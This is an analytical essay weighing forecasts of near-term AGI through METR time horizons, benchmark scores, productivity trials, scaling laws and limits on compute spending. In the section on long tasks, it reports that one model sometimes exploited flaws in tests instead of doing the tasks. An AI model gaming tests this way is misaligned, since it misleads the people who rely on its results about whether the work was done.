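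Even within software, one doubling of the time horizon may be harder than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which could have made progress look faster than it was.

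The easy stretch can't explain all of the speed, though. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, entirely above that stretch. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. Two models are weak evidence for a rate, but the fast pace evidently continued on longer tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a. It fits all these numbers together so that 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))) matches the models' actual scores as closely as possible. No model has to take every test, because two models with no tests in common can be compared through other models that share tests with each. The scale can therefore run from systems that fail nearly everything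 to systems that pass nearly everything.

The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that it grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year means a doubling every four months, and the earlier pace of about 8 points a year means one every seven and a half months.

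These figures are close to METR's fast and slow doubling times, so the speed-up probably isn't specific to METR's tasks. The agreement is partly built in, because the five-point rule comes from models METR had tested. Still, the rule would have fitted badly if only one of the two measures had sped up.

However, a point on the index has no natural meaning. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "AI is hitting a wall" need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. He thinks no measure of AI does this. His objection also applies to extrapolating time horizons. They have followed a straight line on a log scale of hours, but the next tenfold increase may not be as easy as the last.

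### Why percentages mislead

Scores on single tests have risen even more abruptly. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve, the best score reported by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 30.2% in July and 62.7% in September. The September model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% with OpenAI-designed software features for managing its working context, so whether the test is saturated depends on which setup counts.

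A percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so equal improvements in a model don't produce equal changes in its score. Todd says this misled him in early 2025, when he hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as going from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. These steps can be compared using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04 and going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25, but going from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only 1.23. A rise from 96% to 98% also roughly doubles the odds.

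Steady improvement can look uneven in test scores. Suppose a model starts with a 1% success rate on a test, and its odds of success double every two months. After eight months it scores 14%, and a bear may say that it has hardly improved. Eight months later it scores 72%, which looks like a breakthrough. After another eight months it scores 98%, and progress seems to be slowing because the gain is smaller.

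The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this pattern. The best score rose about 7 points a month from March to July and 24 points a month from July to September, which looks like a threefold acceleration. Converted to odds, the score doubled about one and a half times a month in both periods. This comparison is rough because it uses only three results, the first of them close to zero. But it shows why a sudden jump on a test is weak evidence that progress has sped up. Once a model scores close to 100%, the test can't measure further progress.

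### The arithmetic

A time horizon has no upper limit, so bulls can extend its trend into the future. Kwa and colleagues set a target of one work month (167 hours) and estimated in 2025 that AI would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

By May 2026 METR's best models had reached the limit of its task set, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Starting from 16 hours, the number of doublings needed to reach a work month is

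log₂(167/16) = 3.4.

The 80% horizon was much shorter. Todd notes that it reached three hours in April 2026. Getting from there to a work month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/3) = 5.8 doublings. The table also shows the time to reach a work year, counted as twelve of these months.

| Doubling time | Month of work, 50% success | Month of work, 80% success | Year of work, 50% success | Year of work, 80% success |
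|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 17 months | 20 months | 27 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 23 months | 28 months | 38 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 41 months | 49 months | 66 months |

Counting from spring 2026, the 50% horizon reaches a work month in early 2027, mid-2027 or spring 2028, depending on the doubling time. Only the slowest projection takes more than five years to reach a work year at 80% success. Whether the doubling time is 89 days or seven months therefore matters a great deal for deciding whether to expect such systems in 2027, but much less for the five-year bull case.

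Bears can accept this arithmetic and still reject the conclusion, because nobody has shown that AI that completes month-long software tasks could do most expert mental work, in software or elsewhere. The conclusion also requires that the trend continue and that the starting figure be roughly right.

### Few long tasks, and some cheating

The starting figure is very uncertain. Of the 228 tasks in METR's January set, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, which is why the interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artifact.

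Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes exploited flaws in a test instead of doing the task. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if such runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, but did not consider these figures robust. The gap is 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. AI had already passed the work-month mark in June under the lenient rule, but the model was still below 16 hours under the strict one. The strict rule makes more sense for a forecast about useful work, because an employer gets nothing from a program that passes its tests without doing the job.

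Bulls reply that the trend's slope is more certain than its level. If every measured time is wrong by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic chart moves up or down but its slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by rerunning METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but one plausible kind of error shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of four months, that shift would change the arrival date by about five months.

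This is a good answer to errors that affect all tasks alike. It also partly answers Witkin, who argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people METR timed was biased and too small. Uniformly slow workers would make every horizon too long without changing the trend. The answer fails if the bias grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger workers. If it did, typical workers would have taken longer than the recorded times on the long tasks, and the real trend would be faster than the measured one.

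### Succeeding half the time

Marcus also objects to METR's use of a 50% success rate. An AI system that fails at half the tasks it attempts isn't much use unless someone can easily check its work.

METR's 80% figures partly address this. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 207 days for the 50% horizon. If both keep doubling at the same rate, requiring 80% success delays each milestone by a fixed number of doublings. A horizon five times shorter is 2.3 doublings behind, or about nine months at the four-month doubling pace.

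Much professional work needs higher reliability than that, and the objection is stronger there. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. If the fitted curve held at 99%, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of under five minutes. Reaching a 99% horizon of one work month would then take 11 doublings, or about three and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months and six and a half if it doubles every seven. No data support the curve at that level, so these numbers are only illustrative. But for someone who requires near-perfect reliability, the assumed doubling time determines whether the trend reaches month-long tasks within five years.

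### Why a bend is hard to see coming

Nothing grows exponentially forever. Many processes follow an S-curve, which rises quickly and then flattens towards a ceiling. Long before it nears the ceiling, an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential.

In the simplest version, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. It equals r(1 − H/K), where r is the initial growth rate, H is the current horizon and K is the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 hours, AI never reaches a horizon of one work month. Yet with an initial doubling time of four months, the doubling time at a 16-hour horizon would be only 4.8 months. METR's range of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 includes both doubling times, so the measurements can't rule out a ceiling below the threshold that bulls care about.

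METR says it doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and that with only the early part of a curve to work from, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that growth has no ceiling.

Bulls can point out that some exponential trends last a long time. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's Law, the prediction that the density of components on a chip would keep doubling, which held for more than 50 years. But people remember Moore's Law because it lasted, so it is weak evidence of how long exponential trends usually continue.

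The length of METR's series is better evidence. The time horizon has doubled about 15 times, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 16 hours, and the bull needs 3.4 more doublings to reach a work month. If each doubling counts as a successful trial, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 16/19.4, or 82%, that the series will continue that far. For the 5.8 doublings needed to reach a work month at 80% success, the chance is 73%. These figures leave out everything known about what caused the doublings, and they don't estimate how long the next ones will take.

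The causes of the trend could well change. One explanation for the faster pace since 2024 is that companies began to shift computing power into reinforcement learning, which had been a small part of their spending. A company can quickly increase a small share tenfold, but not a large one. If that shift produced much of the speed-up, the doubling time should lengthen as the shift slows, unless total computing power grows faster or AI speeds up the research.

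## From test scores to useful work

Even if time horizons keep doubling, AI could remain poor at most jobs, because the tests might measure something narrower than the ability to do expert work. As Second Thoughts points out, language models had already outscored people on a reading comprehension test by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

### How scores could rise without general ability

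Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* argued in March 2025 that much the same thing was still happening. In his view, a language model can solve little beyond the problems whose solutions appear in its training data and problems very close to those. The data is so vast that nobody has a good sense of which solutions it contains, so people mistake recall for reasoning.

Ruthenis also thinks users supply judgment without noticing. Someone who brainstorms with a model picks out the promising suggestion, asks the model to develop it, and then picks again. He calls this eisegesis, which means reading one's own ideas into a text. Each choice adds very little information (picking one suggestion out of eight takes three bits), but he believes the good results depend on these choices, because a model left alone picks the right idea no more often than chance. At that rate, a model would make five such choices correctly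 only once in 8⁵, or 32,768, tries on average.

His last point is that test tasks are cleaner than real ones. He had suspected that METR's tasks had a hidden flaw, and after reading METR's own account of them, he decided that the flaw was how clean they were.

Together these claims would explain rising scores without any growth in general ability. Each new model would know more solutions, users would keep steering it past its mistakes, and tidy tests would leave out the complications that cause it to fail. Ruthenis thinks real work also requires pursuing a goal through a long problem after it stops resembling anything the model has memorized. He had seen no improvement in this ability since GPT-3.5, a 2022 model.

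### Jagged ability

Researchers call AI's abilities "jagged" because a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems no harder to a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on how the company's researchers use AI agents, reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. They succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

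Bulls often reply that people's abilities are uneven too. Ruthenis rejects the comparison because a person who is bad at chemistry is bad at most of it, so others can predict where she will fail. He thinks a model can do one task and fail at a nearly identical one that any human who managed the first could also do. OpenAI's categories are too broad to test this, since monitoring a run and writing software are different jobs, and a person can also be better at one than the other.

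Jaggedness, or uneven ability across tasks, makes average scores misleading. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, all of which must go right. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each task would finish 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of such jobs. A model that always succeeds at the same nine tasks and always fails the tenth also averages 90%, but it would finish none of them.

### Is it only recall?

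The strict form of the claim about training data has not held up well. Williams notes that in 2026 AI systems produced a computer-checked proof that appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. The solution to an open problem could not have been in the training data. AI systems also found thousands of previously unknown security holes in widely used software. Ruthenis had allowed for something like this, writing that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might no longer hold.

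A bear can still make the weaker claim that models go well beyond their training data only where a computer can check the answer. In a November 2026 guide to the main AI debates, Lee and the journalist Derek Thompson point out that a model can practise a checkable skill, such as coding, millions of times in a few days. Proofs and security holes are also easy to check.

METR's latest tests fit this weaker claim. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another test, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The tests cover only two kinds of judgment, and in the first a handful of specialists graded work in their own field. But a model that had picked up general expertise from coding and mathematics should have done better.

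Developers can also raise scores by training for particular skills. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, by podcaster Dwarkesh (2025), describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where AI models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. It quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks AI companies have spent billions of dollars on experts to write questions and worked answers aimed at the abilities that tests measure. If so, a higher score partly reflects how much a company spent on that skill and is weaker evidence about skills the company did not pay to train.

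METR's tasks are vulnerable to the same problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published the topic of each task in one of its main sets. At the time, METR had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could have lengthened its model's time horizon by training on similar contests, without making the model better at ordinary programming. This doesn't show that any company did so, but Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, think developers sometimes optimize for tests in ways that carry over poorly to real use.

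A bull may argue that AI could do most expert work without learning the way people do, if companies can pay experts to teach models every valuable skill. Teaching would take much longer for jobs with rare skills or results that nobody can score, so this argument is stronger for accountancy than for research.

### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR agrees that its tasks differ from real work in some ways, and Witkin quotes its list of differences. A computer must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgments. No other agents help or compete with the model. Few tasks require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and in few does a single mistake have severe consequences. METR also notes that the task environment mostly stays the same unless the model acts on it. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal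 may shift during the project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

The bulls' best answer comes from the original time-horizon paper. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", using features such as unclear instructions and the need to coordinate with others. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones. If that pattern holds, messiness would delay capable AI by some number of doublings but not prevent it. However, even the messiest tasks could be scored automatically, so the comparison covers only part of the range between a test and a job.

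### Developers with and without AI

If high scores carry over to useful work anywhere, it should be in programming. METR tested this in a randomized trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. This ensured that the results didn't reflect developers choosing to use AI on their harder tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

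The trial used early models and covered expert developers working on large projects they knew well, where a model can help least. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant found it believable that AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but much harder to believe that it still did when he was writing, because newer models needed far less guidance. He warned that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. He had also kept important and open-ended tasks out of the trial, partly to avoid doing them without AI.

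METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
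| New developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and him twenty. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so the true speed-up is likely larger than the table suggests. METR thinks AI was helping developers more by early 2026 but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) criticized people who were quoting the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain.

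Bulls are right that the slowdown found in the 2025 trial is out of date, but no later trial has reliably measured a speed-up, so the evidence depends heavily on self-reports. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, 2 times in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

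Developers in the first trial thought their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. With the same error, a reported threefold speed-up would really be twofold. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same, but even a much larger one would leave some real gain in 2026.

### More code and slightly more software

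Counting finished work avoids the problem of self-reports, but researchers still have to decide what to count. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that 802 developers were producing pull requests (proposed changes to a program) at 2.09 times the baseline rate. Lee and Thompson report that each Anthropic developer now contributes at least eight times as much code as before the company's engineers got its coding agent in early 2025.

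AI's effect on software production is smaller at the stages closer to the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise by a matching amount.

A bottleneck could produce the same numbers even if the extra code is useful, though a bear may conclude that most of it is worthless. If coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of what it was. Releases then rise by 30%, since 1/0.77 = 1.30. On these assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The other 64% of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it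 works, requires the most judgment.

Code quality probably matters too. In SWE-bench, models fix real bugs, and each fix is checked automatically by running the project's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the fixes that had passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

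### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had already paid for, in fields such as architecture, game design and video. The agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That agent predates Claude Opus 4.5 and everything since, so the figure is a useful starting point but poor evidence about AI in late 2026.

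OpenAI's figures are more recent, and they cover tasks that its researchers actually handed to agents:

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Bulls can point out that success on real work at least roughly doubled in seven months while test scores also climbed, which supports their claim that scores and usefulness rise together. But the set of tasks wasn't fixed. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The table overstates progress if staff learned to pick tasks that suit agents, and understates it if they started handing over harder ones.

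Naam uses the same data to argue that the famous charts far overstate the length of real work tasks that AI can complete. He estimates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on test scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster. Without any correction, OpenAI's 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. A full tenfold correction would shrink it to 3.3-fold, which is less than two doublings. Either delay is compatible with the five-year bull case if the real-work horizon grows as fast as the test horizon. Naam says it doesn't, citing his finding that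 OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the test trend predicts.

OpenAI's table suggests why the two sides can read the same data so differently. Fitting METR's curve to the two rows, using the geometric midpoint of each band, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate it doubles every five months, which is close to the test trend. The 80% horizon barely changes, from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough because each month has only two data points, and the 80% estimates extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the table. But they are consistent with agents becoming able to complete much longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

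### "AI as normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan, one of Williams's responsible skeptics, and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor explain the gap between impressive AI and modest effects differently. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption by people and firms each happen at their own speed. Factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged whole buildings around many small motors and retrained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

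They are also skeptical of tests. They argue that a model's high score on the bar exam is weak evidence that it can practise law, because the exam mostly covers knowledge and much of a lawyer's work is hard to put in an exam.

Neither denies that AI is improving. When METR published its more open-ended tests in November 2026, Kapoor welcomed them and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short, according to Newsroom America. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

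Bulls can use most of this theory too. If firms always adopt new technology slowly, then slow adoption is poor evidence that AI can't do the work. Bengio and colleagues note that people need time to fit AI into the way they work. In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Faster, Please! similarly doubted that METR's record results of May 2026 would persuade American companies to hand over control. But lack of trust is ambiguous evidence, because a manager may distrust an agent she has never tried or one she has tried and found unreliable.

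Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is least persuasive inside the AI companies, where adoption is fast. At OpenAI, the average number of agent workdays (eight hours of continuous work by an agent) per researcher per day has risen from 0.5 to 5.7. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once. Those agents still failed at three-quarters of the tasks in the weakest category, which slow adoption can hardly explain.

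### Lacking an ability, having it unreliably, and leaving it unused

A bear who says AI can't do a job may mean that models lack the ability, that they have it but use it unreliably, or that they have it but firms haven't put it to use. People often switch between these claims, although each requires different evidence and leads to a different forecast.

Repeated attempts help to tell a missing ability from an unreliable one. Claude Opus 4.6 reliably solved four of METR's 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, solved another ten some of the time, and never solved the remaining five. Extra attempts would help with the ten, but probably not with the five. The failure to design a single useful evaluation looks more like a missing ability, at least in the models METR tested. If most expert work also requires abilities that models lack, the bull has to explain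 how models will gain them.

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon varies widely with the success rate required. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated it at 4 hours and 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%. The first figure, more than ten times the second, is more relevant to what the model can ever do, and the second to what it can be left alone to do.

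How useful an unreliable agent is depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a person needs T hours for a task, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking the agent's work takes c hours. If the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch. Using the agent then takes the person c + (1 − p)T hours on average, which is less than T only when c is less than pT. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, delegating a three-hour task saves time if checking takes less than 83 minutes. At 25%, the limit is 45 minutes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and in some fields finding the mistake takes nearly as long as doing the work.

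AI ability that goes unused matters for forecasts of wages, profits and growth, but it isn't directly relevant to the five-year bull case. To argue against that case, a bear needs examples of AI failing people who are already trying hard to use it. The most detailed record of such failures currently comes from OpenAI's researchers.

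## More computing power and money as the driver

Bulls expect agents to fail less often as companies spend more on the methods used to build them. They claim that known methods and more resources will be enough to reach AGI without a breakthrough.

In March 2025 Todd made this case by asking how much further his four drivers could go. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms let each unit of it do about three times as much every year. Together they multiplied "effective" computing power by 12 a year. At that rate, by about 2028 pretraining could repeat the 300,000-fold increase between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and GPT-4.

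Reinforcement learning had started with tiny budgets, about $1 million for one well-known Chinese model, so companies could afford to spend perhaps a thousand times more. Models that once reasoned usefully for about a minute could now do the equivalent of an hour's thinking, and Todd expected that to reach a month. He was least sure about agent tools, but small gains in reliability matter a lot there. Raising an agent's success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from 12% to 82%.

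The threefold yearly gain from algorithms supplies 44% (log 3 / log 12) of the growth in effective computing power on a logarithmic scale, but it isn't scaling in the strict sense. So even the bull case needs steady small improvements in method. Bulls think more staff and more experiments will keep producing them.

### What a scaling law predicts

Bulls trust in resources largely because of scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found in how models improve with size, data and computing power. A common form is

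L(C) = E + (C₀/C)^α.

Here L is the average prediction error that pretraining minimizes (the average of −log p), and C is the computing power used in training. E is the error that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate E, C₀ and α from training runs.

To halve the removable part of the error, developers must multiply C by 2^(1/α). If the exponent α is 0.05, that is 2²⁰, or about a million, which would take ten years if C grew fourfold a year. The result is very sensitive to α. If α is 0.15, increasing C about a hundredfold would be enough.

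A small fall in error can represent a large gain in ability, so this return may be better than it looks. Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) presents the dispute as a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Believer points out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power. The Skeptic replies that models already beat people at guessing the next word, so reducing their error further needn't mean progress towards general ability.

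The scaling law predicts a model's average error over trillions of words, but not which abilities the model will gain. Suppose one word in 100,000 can be guessed only by doing arithmetic. If a model raises its probability of getting such words right from 10% to 90%, its average error falls by ln 9 / 100,000, or about 0.00002. That change would be too small to notice on the curve, even though the model has learned arithmetic. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could produce the same fall.

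Rare words and facts may also explain why more data keeps helping. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the limits of scaling, suggests that the world contains a huge number of rare things. Once a model has mastered those that appear once every hundred billion words, it can still learn from those that appear once every trillion. This makes continued improvement plausible, but the next rare things a model learns could be either useful skills or trivia.

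Forecasts based on the error curve have also been too bearish. Patel's Skeptic estimated that training an AI to write a convincing scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations. That is 200 million times the 5 × 10²⁶ assumed earlier for today's largest training run, yet AI systems are already proving open conjectures. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040.

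### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI tracks most of the relevant inputs in *AI chips*, *The finances of AI* and *AI energy use*, and estimates the leading developers' share of them in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending (money for buildings and equipment) that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft report each quarter.

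| Input | Growth | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest training runs | 4–5 times a year | Few data on closed models after early 2025 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's total computing power | About 4 times a year | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | About 2.5 times a year | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times a year | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI |
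| Capital spending by the four companies | 84% in a year | Over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| Power capacity of the largest data center | Doubles every 10 months | Since mid-2024 | Epoch AI |

Most of this growth comes from higher spending. AI chips deliver about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so 84% more spending buys about 2.4 times as much computing power (1.84 × 1.3), close to the measured growth in chip sales.

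The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world total because they have taken a larger share of AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world produces chips. Continued fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year.

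### What could stop the growth before 2030

Epoch AI has generally concluded that the growth can last until 2030. Its report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined electric power, chip production, data and the delays in moving information between chips, and judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the figure assumed here for today's largest run, so the largest run would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year for four years. A later report, *AI in 2030*, again found that existing trends could continue, and named investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

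Larger data centers take longer to build. xAI completed its first Colossus data center in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data center takes one to three years and that Meta's planned Hyperion site will take four to five. Companies must therefore commit money before they know how well the previous generation of models will sell. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, compared with 1.9 gigawatts for all of OpenAI's data centers together at the end of 2025.

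**Money** probably sets the firmest limit. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. If $725 billion grew by 77% a year, roughly the 2026 rate, yearly spending after four years would be

725 × 1.77⁴ ≈ $7,100 billion.

That is about $7 trillion, or roughly 7% of the world's current output and a fifth of America's. Spending that much would require AI to be producing enormous economic gains by then. Growth may slow well before 2030. The trend requires $1.28 trillion in 2027, but LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of at most $1.16 trillion.

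AI companies can borrow for a while to spend more than they earn. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided for Anthropic's chips and data centers. Most of the lenders have protection from Broadcom or Google, which profit from selling or deploying the chips. On the chip debt, lenders accepted 5.75% interest for the largest protected portion but demanded 8.5% for an unprotected portion that would be repaid last. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power, and noted that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May.

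The big companies' late-October results make that conclusion look less secure. Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was negative $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the three companies and Microsoft lost $900 billion in market value after announcing their results, even though Google's cloud revenue had doubled. Investors were still lending, but they were starting to question their returns.

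In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, argues that training text could run short even if the money lasts. Many leading models use only a small part of their parameters for each word, which saves computing power but requires more data. He estimates that a model using one parameter in 32 learns most efficiently from about 240 word fragments per active parameter. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per fragment, so the ideal amount of text for C operations is √(40C) fragments. For a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which he thinks feasible around 2028, that comes to about 1,400 trillion fragments.

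The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by spring 2025 held about 40 trillion fragments of text. Repeating text up to about five times works almost as well as adding new text, but a developer with 100 trillion fragments would have to use each one 14 times. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a later discussion, explains that a scaling law can still be right about what more text would achieve after developers have run out of text. Developers can turn to video, or to reinforcement learning, in which models generate their own practice material.

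### Why the chance may peak before 2030

The researcher Carl Shulman offers a different argument for expecting AGI soon. Nobody knows how many resources AGI requires, but developers are moving quickly through the range that might be enough. If the required amount lies in that range, AGI is most likely to arrive in the years when developers get through the largest share of it. Davidson used the same reasoning when counting doublings.

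Nesov estimates that the computing power of the largest AI training systems grew 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026, partly because each system cost far more than the last. On that trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI has become far more capable by then. By his estimates, once spending stops rising, computing power would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

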